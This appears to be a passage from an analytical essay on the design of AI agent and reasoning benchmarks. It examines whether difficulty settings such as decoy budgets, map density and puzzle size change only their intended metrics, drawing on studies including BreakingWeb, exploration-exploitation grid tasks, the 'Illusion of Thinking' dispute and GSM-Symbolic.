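The answer matters for the score too, because the benchmark stops a run after 600 steps. MiniMax M2.1 averaged 454 steps per task, so it may well have reached the limit on some of them. If decoys use up steps, some of the decline with B could come from agents running out of time. Step counts also vary greatly between models. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model averaged only 134 on the same tasks, so a high count can reflect how the agent works as much as the length of the task.

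A third knob makes tool calls fail at random, with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Yang and colleagues found that failures lowered scores throughout, and lowered them most on tasks with many hidden slots and decoys. The larger drop on those tasks is plausible, since longer tasks involve more calls that can fail. But they tested only one model, on the course domain, which has one task per combination of H and B, so each cell of those heatmaps presumably comes from a single task.

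### What the decoy budget counts

To fill in the matrix, an evaluator also has to know what B means, and *AgentCE-Bench* describes it in two ways. In its account of the generator, B is the total number of decoys shared among the hidden slots. With a budget of 15, for example, five hidden slots might receive 7, 5, 2, 1 and 0 decoys. But in its description of the experiments, every hidden slot has 25 candidates, including one right answer and b decoys, which would make the budget a number per slot.

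The decoy budget is much more likely to be a total shared across slots than a number per slot. With 25 decoys per slot, a list of 25 candidates would have no room for the right answer. Generating the tasks would also be infeasible. With 21 decoys in each of 21 slots, the generator would have to check 22^20 combinations of earlier choices, or about 7 × 10^26, before accepting a decoy for the last slot. Sharing 25 decoys between 21 slots never requires more than a few million checks. However, a shared total doesn't fit a task with one hidden slot and a budget of 25, which would need 26 candidates. Either that task's list is longer or it has fewer decoys than its labeled budget.

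If the budget is shared, raising H spreads the decoys more thinly. The next table shows this for a budget of 10, assuming that the generator spreads decoys as evenly as possible, although it actually splits them unevenly. The last column counts the ways to fill the grid that satisfy every local constraint, only one of which is correct.

| Hidden slots | Decoys per hidden slot | Ways to satisfy the local constraints |
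|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 5 | 2 | 243 |
| 11 | 0.9 | 1,024 |
| 21 | 0.5 | 1,024 |

The typical slot has fewer decoys and becomes easier as the number of hidden slots grows, but the schedule as a whole becomes harder to guess. A change in score between H = 1 and H = 11 therefore mixes the effect of a longer task with these two effects of rearranging the decoys. A per-slot budget would have a similar problem, because ten decoys per slot means 50 in total with five slots and 210 with 21.

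The evaluator can avoid this problem in two ways. They can compare levels of H only on tasks without decoys, where there is nothing to rearrange. To study H with decoys present, they can keep the same decoys in the same few slots and lengthen the task by hiding other slots that have no decoys.

### Naming one target skill per variant

Designers can also try to separate difficulties by labelling them. *PrimBench*, the documentation for a benchmark that uses software called WebStress, describes tasks for web-browsing agents on imitations of sites such as Gmail and Amazon. Each task has an ordinary version and a *variant* in which something on the site goes wrong. Each variant is labelled with one of seven target skills, such as grounding (picking the right item on the page) or verification (checking that an action worked). The ordinary task and its variant may involve at most two skills between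 them. According to the documentation, a drop in score from the ordinary version to the variant therefore isolates the failing skill.

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) call the benchmark BreakingWeb and describe it as having 519 pairs of tasks. They confirm the labelling rule but make a weaker claim about it. They acknowledge that recovering from a problem can take more than one skill, and they say the labels serve only to organise the catalogue and the analysis.

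One of their own examples shows why this caution is right. The agent has to add the cheapest electronics item, a charging cable, to a shopping cart. The variant, labeled grounding, adds three similar cables at the same price, and the site ignores the first two attempts to add anything to the cart while reporting success. An agent that picks the right cable but doesn't check the cart fails the task, which counts as a failure on a grounding variant.

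False reports of success may account for most of the drop in pass rates. Variants with only decoys lowered pass rates by 4.8 points, variants with only false reports of success by 51.5, and variants with both by 57.1. These groups contain different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. In a controlled follow-up, Yin and colleagues applied the two problems separately and together to the same 60 tasks. They estimated an interaction of 6.1 points, but the 95% interval, from −2.2 to 14.4, is too wide to show whether the problems reinforce each other.

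Yin and colleagues also varied the strength of each problem. As the number of attempts the site ignored rose from zero to three, the pass rate fell steadily for all three agents tested. Adding more decoys produced no steady decline. They explain that extra decoys can change the page layout, the sorting and which candidate comes first, so this knob changes more than the amount of clutter. They therefore did not use it as evidence that stronger interventions make tasks harder.

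The benchmark's labels describe the rows of a response matrix, and its pass rate supplies only one column. Yin and colleagues come closer to a second column by classifying how agents failed. Backtracking variants are meant to test whether an agent abandons a blocked path and tries another. Among the six main agents' classified failures on these variants, 88% ended with the agent declaring the task finished when a required change was missing, compared with only 73% on the variants that target verification.

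## Grid maps meant to separate exploration errors from exploitation errors

Yin and colleagues classified failures by how a run ended, whereas Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) check every step of a run in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*. Exploration means searching for new information, and exploitation means using the information an agent already has. An agent that fails a long task may have done either one badly, and its success rate doesn't distinguish between them. Their benchmark therefore gives each ability its own error score and has settings meant to require more of one ability or the other.

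### A hidden map and a graph of prerequisites

The agent moves one cell at a time on a grid it cannot see. When it visits a cell, it learns which neighbouring cells are open and whether the cell contains a *node*, one part of the task. Nodes have prerequisites. In a cooking version, the agent has to find pasta and tomato sauce before it can make tomato pasta. Some nodes require all their prerequisites and others require any one of them.

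To complete a node, the agent has to stand on it with the prerequisites already met. If it arrives too early, it has to come back. Finding a node reveals the names of the nodes directly before and after it in the graph, but not their locations. The agent succeeds if it completes the goal node within a step limit that it doesn't know.

In the main experiment, the nodes have random names such as D7UX, so the agent can't guess the right order from their meaning. The agent also gets no map, so it has to track the grid from the record of its own moves.

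### When a step counts as an error

Park and colleagues call a node *pending* when the agent has found it and met its prerequisites but hasn't completed it. The pending nodes and the known but unvisited cells determine the agent's targets, which are the places it could usefully go.

| Situation | Pending nodes | Known unvisited cells | Targets | An error counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | None | Some | Unvisited cells | Exploration |
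| Finish | The goal | Some or none | The goal | Exploitation |
| Return | Some, but not the goal | None | Pending nodes | Exploitation |
| Choice | Some, but not the goal | Some | Unvisited cells and pending nodes | Both |

In the choice situation, the better option depends on parts of the map that the agent hasn't seen, so the rule accepts either one. Park and colleagues want to flag only steps that "no reasonable strategy would produce".

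Entering a new cell or completing a pending node is progress and never counts as an error. Any other step is an error unless it has *gain*, meaning that it brings the agent closer to at least one target.

When there are several targets, an agent can waste steps that all have gain. If it stands halfway between two unvisited cells, it can pace back and forth forever, and each step will bring it closer to one of them. To catch this, Park and colleagues compute a *stale score* over the moves since the last progress,

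S = c + e + n.

Here c is the number of separate loops in the path, e is the number of times the path crosses an edge between two cells after already crossing it twice, and n is the number of times the path visits a cell after already visiting it twice. A step with gain is still an error if there are several targets and the step raises S.

One of their examples uses three cells in a row, here called A, B and C. The agent walks A–B–C–B–A–B–C without making progress. S stays at zero for the first four moves, since going down a branch and back once is reasonable. The fifth move is the third crossing between A and B and the third visit to B, so S rises to 2. The sixth is the third crossing between B and C, which raises S to 3 and brings the total to two errors in six moves.

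The rule is more lenient about loops. In another example, an agent circles a block of four cells. The fourth move closes the loop and counts as an error. The next three moves do not count, but every move from the eighth on would. When the goal is pending, by contrast, every step that fails to bring the agent closer immediately counts as an error. The same carelessness can therefore produce different error rates in different situations.

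### The settings and the main experiment

The map setting has three levels, which change node density and corridor width together. The last row of this table is the approximate map size for an eight-node task, calculated from the density.

| | High exploration demand | Medium | High exploitation demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes per cell | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Corridor width in cells | 2–3 | 1–3 | 1 |
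| Cells for eight nodes | 80 | 32 | 20 |

The graph setting raises the number of nodes from four to six to eight. The harder levels also give more nodes an alternative set of prerequisites, and the hardest level allows up to three prerequisites per set instead of two. Alternative sets give the agent more than one way to complete a node, so adding them might make the task easier.

Three map levels and three graph levels make nine types of map. Park and colleagues ran each type with three random seeds and eight prompts, or 216 episodes per model. The prompts were four strategy instructions, each in a default version and a reasoning version.

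Across 13 models, the success rate fell almost linearly with the logarithm of exploration error, which accounted for about 95% of the variation in success (R² = 0.947). For exploitation error, R² was only 0.006. The two scores are also useful when success rates are too high to distinguish models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but in the second half of an episode Gemini explored more, while Claude tended to head directly for the goal.

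These fits compare models, as the correlations between benchmarks do, so they don't test the settings. An evaluator also needs to know whether a larger map changes a given model's exploitation error.

The strong fit may also be partly due to how runs end. A successful agent stops, while a stuck agent keeps wandering until it reaches the step limit and makes more exploration errors because it hasn't succeeded. On one map, Claude Opus 4.6 finished after 102 steps, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were still going at step 228.

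The R² of 0.006 comes from only 13 models, so it is weak evidence that exploitation error and success are unrelated. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval that extends to about 0.6 in one direction, so exploitation error could account for about a third of the variation in success.

### What happened when the settings changed

Park and colleagues tested the settings in an appendix, using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. They ran each test 96 times, using three seeds on each of 32 maps. For the graph setting, they fixed the map at eight by eight cells.

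| Setting | Exploration error | Exploitation error |
|---|---|---|
| Map, towards more exploration demand | Rises | No strong relationship |
| Number of nodes, on a fixed map | Rises | Falls |

If the map setting worked as intended, exploitation error would rise as the maps required more exploitation. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this relationship is weak. They suggest that the errors depend heavily on the path an agent takes, since a few different moves can lead to a very different run.

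The setting itself may also be responsible. A density of 0.4 counts as high exploitation demand, but it also puts the nodes closer together, which shortens each trip back to a pending node. Park and colleagues argue that exploitation error fell when they added nodes to a fixed map because the shorter distances reduced the exploitation demand. By that reasoning, their "high exploitation" maps should make exploitation easier. Those maps probably devote a larger share of the steps to exploitation without making any of those steps harder, in which case there is no reason to expect a higher error rate.

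The results might also differ for another model. In a separate experiment on four handmade maps, Park and colleagues replaced the random names with cooking terms. GPT-4.1's exploration error fell from 0.284 to 0.177, while its exploitation error rose from 0.017 to 0.029. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, exploration error rose from 0.181 to 0.241 and exploitation error fell from 0.091 to 0.015. Each condition had few runs, but both errors moved in opposite directions for the two models, which is a good reason to fill in a separate response matrix for each model.

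### Leakage that comes from the definitions

Even with unlimited runs, several features of the benchmark would prevent each setting from changing only its intended metric. The clearest example is the map setting, for which Park and colleagues write that "low exploration demand implies high exploitation demand and vice versa". Changing this setting therefore changes both demands, so neither error score can serve as an off-target metric.

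The two scores also share data. An error in the choice situation adds one to both, so they can rise together even if only one ability caused the errors. Lu and colleagues required a metric to be held out from the definition of its trait, but two metrics also must not share data with each other.

Each score is a rate, and its denominator depends on the agent's path:

exploration error = errors in search and choice / steps in search and choice

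exploitation error = errors in finish, return and choice / steps in finish, return and choice.

An invented example shows how this can produce leakage. Suppose an agent makes errors on 10% of search steps, 5% of choice steps and 20% of finish steps on each of two maps. The maps differ only in that the second has more choice steps, perhaps because more nodes are pending at once.

| | First map | Second map |
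|---|---|---|
| Search steps (errors) | 60 (6) | 60 (6) |
| Choice steps (errors) | 20 (1) | 60 (3) |
| Finish steps (errors) | 20 (4) | 20 (4) |
| Exploration error | 8.75% | 7.5% |
| Exploitation error | 12.5% | 8.75% |

Both scores improve even though the agent is just as careless as before in every situation. The same mechanism might explain some of the fall in GPT-4.1's exploitation error on larger graphs. Park and colleagues recognise the problem with the denominators and advise readers to use the scores as summaries of behaviour alongside success rates, not as a complete measure for ranking agents.

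A further problem is that lowering the density also gives the agent more steps, because the step limit is three times the number of open cells. With eight nodes and every cell open, the limit would be about 60 steps at a density of 0.4 and 240 at 0.1. The two runs that were still going at step 228 are consistent with a map of 76 open cells, where the limit would be 228. A proportional limit makes sense for measuring success, because a larger map takes longer to cross.

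But the step limit affects the error rates of agents that get stuck. Suppose an agent searches without error for 40 steps, then wanders over old ground and makes an error on every second step. With a limit of 60 steps, it makes 10 errors, and its exploration error is 17%. With a limit of 240, it makes 100 errors, and its exploration error is 42%. An evaluator could avoid this by counting errors over the same number of steps on every map, though an agent may finish a small map in fewer steps.

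### Prompts as a second test

Park and colleagues also changed the agent's instructions while keeping the maps the same. They told GPT-4.1 to prioritize unvisited cells in one prompt, to go first to nodes that were ready to complete in another, and to balance the two in a third. This table shows the changes relative to a prompt with no strategy, with the intended effects in bold.

| Prompt | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Success rate |
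|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | **−0.024** (0.123 to 0.099) | −0.013 (0.143 to 0.130) | +17 points (63% to 80%) |
| Exploit | +0.029 (0.123 to 0.152) | **−0.014** (0.143 to 0.129) | −13 points (63% to 50%) |
| Balance | −0.019 (0.123 to 0.104) | +0.006 (0.143 to 0.149) | +9 points (63% to 72%) |

As Park and colleagues conclude, the explore and exploit prompts each reduced the intended error, but neither seems to have changed only that error. The exploit prompt raised exploration error by twice as much as it lowered exploitation error. The explore prompt lowered exploitation error almost exactly as much as the exploit prompt did, so an evaluator could not tell which prompt was used from exploitation error alone.

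Some of these differences may be noise. The success rates are consistent with 54 episodes per prompt, which would make the explore prompt's 17-point gain about two standard errors if we treat the episodes as unpaired. The error scores also seem to depend on details of the calculation. In another comparison, GPT-4.1 again succeeded 63% of the time without extra help, but its exploration error was 0.297 instead of 0.123. That gap is seven times the explore prompt's effect on exploration error. The two comparisons might have used different sets of episodes or averaged them differently. Pooling all steps, for example, gives long failed runs more weight.

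Stronger instructions would give a clearer test. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) splits an agent's results into an exploration gap and an exploitation gap. To find upper and lower bounds on exploration, it includes prompts that don't mention the task and simply tell the agent to explore or exploit.

Park and colleagues got their largest improvement by adding a memory summary to every turn. The summary contained only information the agent had already received, including a list of reachable unvisited cells and a list of nodes ready to complete. It lowered GPT-4.1's exploration error from 0.297 to 0.053 and its exploitation error from 0.160 to 0.044, and raised its success rate from 63.0% to 92.6%. Because the agent got both lists at once, the result can't show whether the two error scores are separate. An easy test would be to give the agent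 one list at a time. If the scores are separate, the list of unvisited cells should mainly reduce exploration error, and the list of ready nodes should mainly reduce exploitation error.

### Noise, and agents with one known fault

Park and colleagues attribute the weaker trends partly to having only three seeds per condition. Even at temperature 0, the same model can take quite different paths in different runs. They expect a larger experiment to show cleaner trends. They also note that errors, success rates and map difficulty depend on several intertwined factors. More runs would reduce the noise, but would not remove the shared errors or changing denominators.

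Simulated agents could separate these problems because the evaluator would know each agent's fault. A simple program can remember every cell and find the shortest known route. The evaluator could then add one fault to it, keep the fault's strength fixed, and run the program at every level of the settings. Park and colleagues don't report such a test, but their error rule is precise enough to predict some of the results.

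Suppose a program searches badly, often revisiting old cells when nothing is pending, but always takes the shortest route to a pending node. It makes errors only in the search situation. A node becomes pending just as the agent makes progress, which resets the stale score, and the shortest route from there never repeats a cell. The benchmark therefore correctly gives the program zero exploitation error on every map.

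The opposite fault does raise both error rates. Suppose a program searches perfectly but often loses its way when it tries to return to a pending node. In 100 steps, it might make no errors in 60 search steps, 6 errors in 30 choice steps and 3 errors in 10 finish steps. Its exploitation error would be 9/40, or 22.5%, but its exploration error would also be 6/90, or 6.7%, because errors in choice steps count toward both.

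Another program might forget about pending nodes and keep exploring. This is a serious exploitation failure, but every new cell counts as progress, so the program could be charged with no errors until it had visited the whole map. A larger map would add more of these error-free steps to the denominator and could lower the program's exploitation error, even though its fault was the same.

An evaluator could remove the shared errors by scoring the search situation separately from the finish and return situations, and putting choice steps in a third column. Park and colleagues' plots of individual runs already distinguish pure exploration errors, pure exploitation errors and errors that count as both. But an agent reaches the finish situation only after it has found the goal and met its prerequisites, so weak explorers would contribute little data on exploitation.

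*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) avoids the overlap by testing exploration and exploitation in separate tasks. The tasks are bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options whose rewards it doesn't know in advance. Separate tasks can't, however, measure how well an agent decides when to stop exploring and use what it has found.

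An evaluator could keep both abilities in one task by fixing the map and node positions and changing only which nodes depend on which. An agent rarely has to turn back if the prerequisites come in roughly the order it is likely to find them. Reversing that order would force more return trips without changing the number of cells to discover or the step limit. This setting would be more likely to raise only the demand for exploitation, and the evaluator could use the simulated agents to check whether it did.

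## Puzzle size and answer length: the dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A larger puzzle usually needs a longer answer, just as a larger map in Park and colleagues' benchmark meant a longer walk. This side effect was at the centre of a public dispute in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. It reported that the models' accuracy fell to almost zero once a puzzle passed a certain size, and interpreted this as a limit on their ability to reason.

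### Four puzzles and one size setting

In the Tower of Hanoi, N disks sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges N stacked blocks.

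| Puzzle | Moves needed | Size at which accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Roughly proportional to N | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to N | About 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's large model, each with and without reasoning, as well as o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek reasoning model. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and had to write out every move. A simulator checked the moves, and a single illegal one made the whole answer wrong.

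On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well as the reasoning versions or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, and both kinds of model scored zero on large ones. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but they began to write less near the size where their accuracy collapsed, although most were far below their output limits. Putting a solution method in the prompt barely changed that size.

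### How a score can collapse while accuracy per move stays flat

In a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with N disks, the solver has to move N − 1 disks out of the way before moving the largest one, then move them back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767, although the rules stay the same.

Errors compound over these moves, as they would over the hidden slots in *AgentCE-Bench*. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999 and its errors are independent, its chance of a correct solution is 0.999 raised to the number of moves.

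| Disks | Moves | Accuracy per move | Whole solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 99.9% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 99.9% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 99.9% | 2% |

An evaluator who saw only the last column could easily conclude that the model's reasoning breaks down at around ten disks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate how many steps H a model can complete with a success rate of s when its accuracy per step is p:

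H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets each move right with probability 0.999 has an even chance of completing 693 moves without an error, which is between nine and ten disks. If it made a tenth as many errors, it would have an even chance of completing 6,931 moves, which is between 12 and 13 disks. A tenfold reduction in errors would therefore look like a gain of only about three disks.

### Accuracy per move in Apple's results

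Apple's results suggest that accuracy per move fell as the puzzles grew, although compounding errors alone could have caused the collapse. With reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly every puzzle with five disks. If that means at least 90%, constant accuracy per move would give at least 42% at eight disks, but the model solved almost none.

The position of the first illegal move also suggests that accuracy fell. In one comparison that Shojaee and colleagues describe, the same model made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest solutions to both puzzles begin with the same 1,023 moves, because the two extra disks stay in place until then. The larger puzzle thus seems to have lowered accuracy on identical moves, perhaps because the chains of thought were shorter on larger puzzles.

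This comparison isn't conclusive, because the simulator counts any legal move as correct, even one in the wrong direction, and the model may have strayed from the shortest solution. For the same reason, the simulator can't directly measure accuracy per move.

### Output limits

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which was written mostly by the language model Claude Opus. The paper argues that the answers were too long for the models' output limits. For Claude and DeepSeek, the limit was 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

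Lawsen's original estimate assumed that a model rewrites the entire list of moves at every step. The output would then grow with the square of the number of moves and reach the token limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. After readers pointed out that models write the long list only once, Lawsen corrected the estimate to about ten tokens per move. At that rate, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens and 12 need about 41,000, both within the limit, but 13 need about 82,000, which exceeds it. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested up to eight disks, with a 30,000-token limit that no answer reached.

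Lawsen then argued that the models stop early to avoid writing a long answer, citing an output that ended with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early would leave an incomplete list of legal moves. Shojaee and colleagues replied that illegal moves usually appear long before the end, at around move 40 or 50 of the 255 that eight disks require. This is a good reply for the puzzle sizes where the collapse began. Shojaee and colleagues accepted the concern about very long answers and removed puzzles with more than 12 disks.

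They also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0 to test whether randomness in long outputs caused the collapse. Its accuracy collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so removing the randomness didn't help. However, a model can make mistakes without randomness, and those mistakes still compound. The Tower of Hanoi also has only one starting position per size, so repeated runs at temperature 0 give nearly the same answer and are little more than one attempt.

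### Impossible crossings and easy long ones

Lawsen's second objection was clearly right. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the original study included such puzzles and counted models' answers to them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from the revised version, noting that most models had already failed with three pairs, so the collapse remains.

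Another problem with the size setting in this puzzle is that going from three pairs to four also changed the boat's capacity. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for up to three pairs and a three-person boat for more.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) varied the number of pairs and the boat's capacity separately. They used only solvable puzzles, with ten attempts at each. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

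A boat for four makes the puzzle easy because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and this can repeat until everyone is across. Actors always travel with their own agents, so nobody breaks the rule. With five pairs and a boat for three, few sequences work and the solver has to search for one. A puzzle can therefore be easier than another even if it is larger and needs a much longer answer.

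### A program in place of a move list

Lawsen also asked several models to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for a firm conclusion. The program is equally short for any number of disks, so answer length is no longer a problem. But the size setting also becomes useless, since a program that solves three disks solves 15 as well. Textbooks often include this program, so a model may have memorized it.

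Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether models can carry out the steps themselves. They compare a model with tools to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. That is a fair defence of the task they chose, but a long list of moves tests both finding a method and carrying it out without error. They also found that supplying the method didn't help, which is what one would expect if the models already knew it and made mistakes in carrying it out.

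This finding is less informative for Checker Jumping. The method supplied for that puzzle was a search that tries moves and backtracks when it gets stuck, so the model still had to work out which moves to make.

The remaining disagreement is largely about whether accurately following a known procedure for hundreds of steps counts as reasoning. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a Communications of the ACM essay that welcomed Apple's result, concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

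### Longer tasks with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. At each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The words supply the plan, so any failure comes from carrying it out.

All but the two smallest models in the main experiment were nearly perfect on the first step. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the constant error rate in the formula for H is wrong for these models.

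To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors. With no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which they attribute to the longer text. Accuracy fell further as they added errors. They call this *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own. Much larger models were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

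Qwen3's reasoning models did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each new turn without referring to those answers.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured how many each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If accuracy per step were constant, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. An 11-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 2,047 moves, which is close to GPT-5's 2,176 words, although adding a number is not the same as moving a disk.

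### Changing the answer length but not the puzzle

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, separated answer length from puzzle size in the Tower of Hanoi itself. They always used ten disks and varied only how many of the first moves a model had to write. The prompt included a simple rule for finding each move, and random labels on the disks kept the models from reciting a memorised solution. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed as the number of moves grew. A longer answer is therefore enough to cause a collapse, even when the puzzle stays the same size.

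Raju and Netrapalli found that a constant, independent error rate fits their results poorly across the tasks they studied. They propose that small errors build up in a model's attention mechanism, which picks out the relevant parts of the text, until one of them is large enough to produce a wrong token. This leads to the formula

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where c is the length of the task, r is the noise per token, q is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. If q is 2, the formula simplifies to

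accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If we choose r so that the formula gives 88% accuracy for 127 moves, as in the earlier table, it gives 41% for 255 moves and 3% for 1,023. A constant error rate would give 77% and 36%. The formula fitted most of their eight tasks well, but it has two adjustable parameters, so the good fit is only weak evidence that attention errors are the cause.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried to remove the effect of length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently at about eight disks, and they concluded that output length was not the difficulty. This is good evidence against output limits as the cause. But the model still had to get all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle right, so errors could still compound. It also had to resume the solution partway through, which may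 be harder than continuing a list.

### One move at a time

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, went further and used a separate call for each move, giving the model only the current position and a strategy for choosing the next move. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step. When errors are this rare, running each step several times and taking a vote removes most of them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used this approach to solve 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. So models can still handle the individual moves in very large puzzles, at least when given them one at a time.

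This was not true of Checker Jumping. Most steps were easy, but a few had error rates above 50%. This happened from 12 checkers of each colour upward for o4-mini, and at 15 for GPT-5.2. On the hardest steps, the models typically chose a correct move but then miscopied the board, losing or adding a checker in a long row of identical ones. Enlarging this puzzle therefore also makes copying harder. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers to avoid this, but they didn't test it.

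Voting fails on such steps because the model usually makes the same mistake. These are GPT-5.2's results with voting, over 50 runs at each size.

| Checkers of each colour | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 20% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |

The model's success rate rises and falls as checkers are added. An evaluator who tested only 13, 15 and 17 checkers would conclude that the model could barely solve the puzzle, while one who tested only 14 and 16 would conclude that it almost always could.

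### Newer models

There seem to be no published results on these puzzles for the frontier models of late 2026, and the closest come from earlier in the year. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro succeeds at block-stacking problems and that the length of its reasoning grows in proportion to the number of steps. GPT-5.2's failures in Checker Jumping came at a low reasoning setting and with a separate call for each move, so they may understate its ability.

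Apple's collapse points describe models from early 2025 and are weak evidence about current ones. A newer model could solve puzzles with several more disks just by making fewer errors. Any model that can run code can solve far larger puzzles, since models from 2025 could already write a program to solve them.

Researchers still use puzzle size to measure reasoning. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which includes GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview among its models, calls the Tower of Hanoi "a clean axis" for testing how well models keep track of long-range dependencies. But it also notes that each extra disk doubles the length of the solution and that errors compound, so adding disks doesn't test that ability alone.

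### Separating size from length

An evaluator can vary the number of disks and the number of requested moves independently, for example by using 7, 9 and 11 disks and asking for the first 30, 60 or 120 moves of the shortest solution. The correct moves are identical for all three sizes, because the first 127 moves involve only the seven smallest disks and the number of disks is always odd. If accuracy falls as more moves are requested, answer length is responsible, and if it falls as disks are added, the larger puzzle has made the same moves harder.

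This design can't show whether moves involving the larger disks are harder. To test that, the evaluator could start from random positions along the solution and ask for one move at a time, so that the answer has the same length at every puzzle size. The evaluator should score each move against the best available one and record illegal moves, legal but wrong moves, and early stops separately.

The single-move results can also be used to predict the score on a whole solution. If a model is 99.9% accurate at each of the 255 positions in an eight-disk puzzle, compounding errors alone would give a score of 77%. A score of 30% on complete move lists would mean that writing the moves in one long answer lowers accuracy further, perhaps through self-conditioning or accumulated noise.

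Showing that accuracy per move stays flat requires a very small equivalence margin. A margin of five points would be useless, because a fall from 99.9% to 99.5% per move cuts the eight-disk score from 77% to 28%, and even a fall to 99.8% cuts it to 60%. Lakens's formula gives a sample size of about 17,000 scored moves at each level for a margin of 0.1 points, if the moves are independent. That is about 67 complete eight-disk solutions, so Apple's 25 attempts per size would have been too few.

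## Changing the names and numbers in maths word problems

Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi is supposed to make the puzzle harder. Test designers also make changes that aren't supposed to affect difficulty, for instance to give each class a new version of the same exam. The psychologist Sidney Irvine, who studied computer-generated tests, used *radical* for a feature that affects a question's difficulty and *incidental* for one that doesn't. In a word problem about shopping, the number of calculations should be a radical and the shopper's name an incidental.

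A selective knob changes one radical (a feature that affects difficulty) and otherwise only incidentals (features that don't). If a designer mistakes a radical for an incidental, the knob will also move metrics it wasn't meant to move. Whether the numbers in a word problem are incidentals is disputed, because changing them can make the arithmetic harder even when the reasoning stays the same.

### Fifty versions of each problem

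*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. Each template lists the permitted values and any conditions they must meet, such as a division giving a whole number. Filling in each template 50 times produced 50 exams of 100 questions. A model that had seen the GSM8K questions in training might do better on the originals than on these new versions.

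They also wrote templates with one clause removed, with one or two clauses added, and with an added clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one question of the last kind, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

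| Change | What it should make harder | What it should leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| New names | Nothing | The whole calculation |
| New numbers | Nothing | The reasoning steps and, roughly, the difficulty of the arithmetic |
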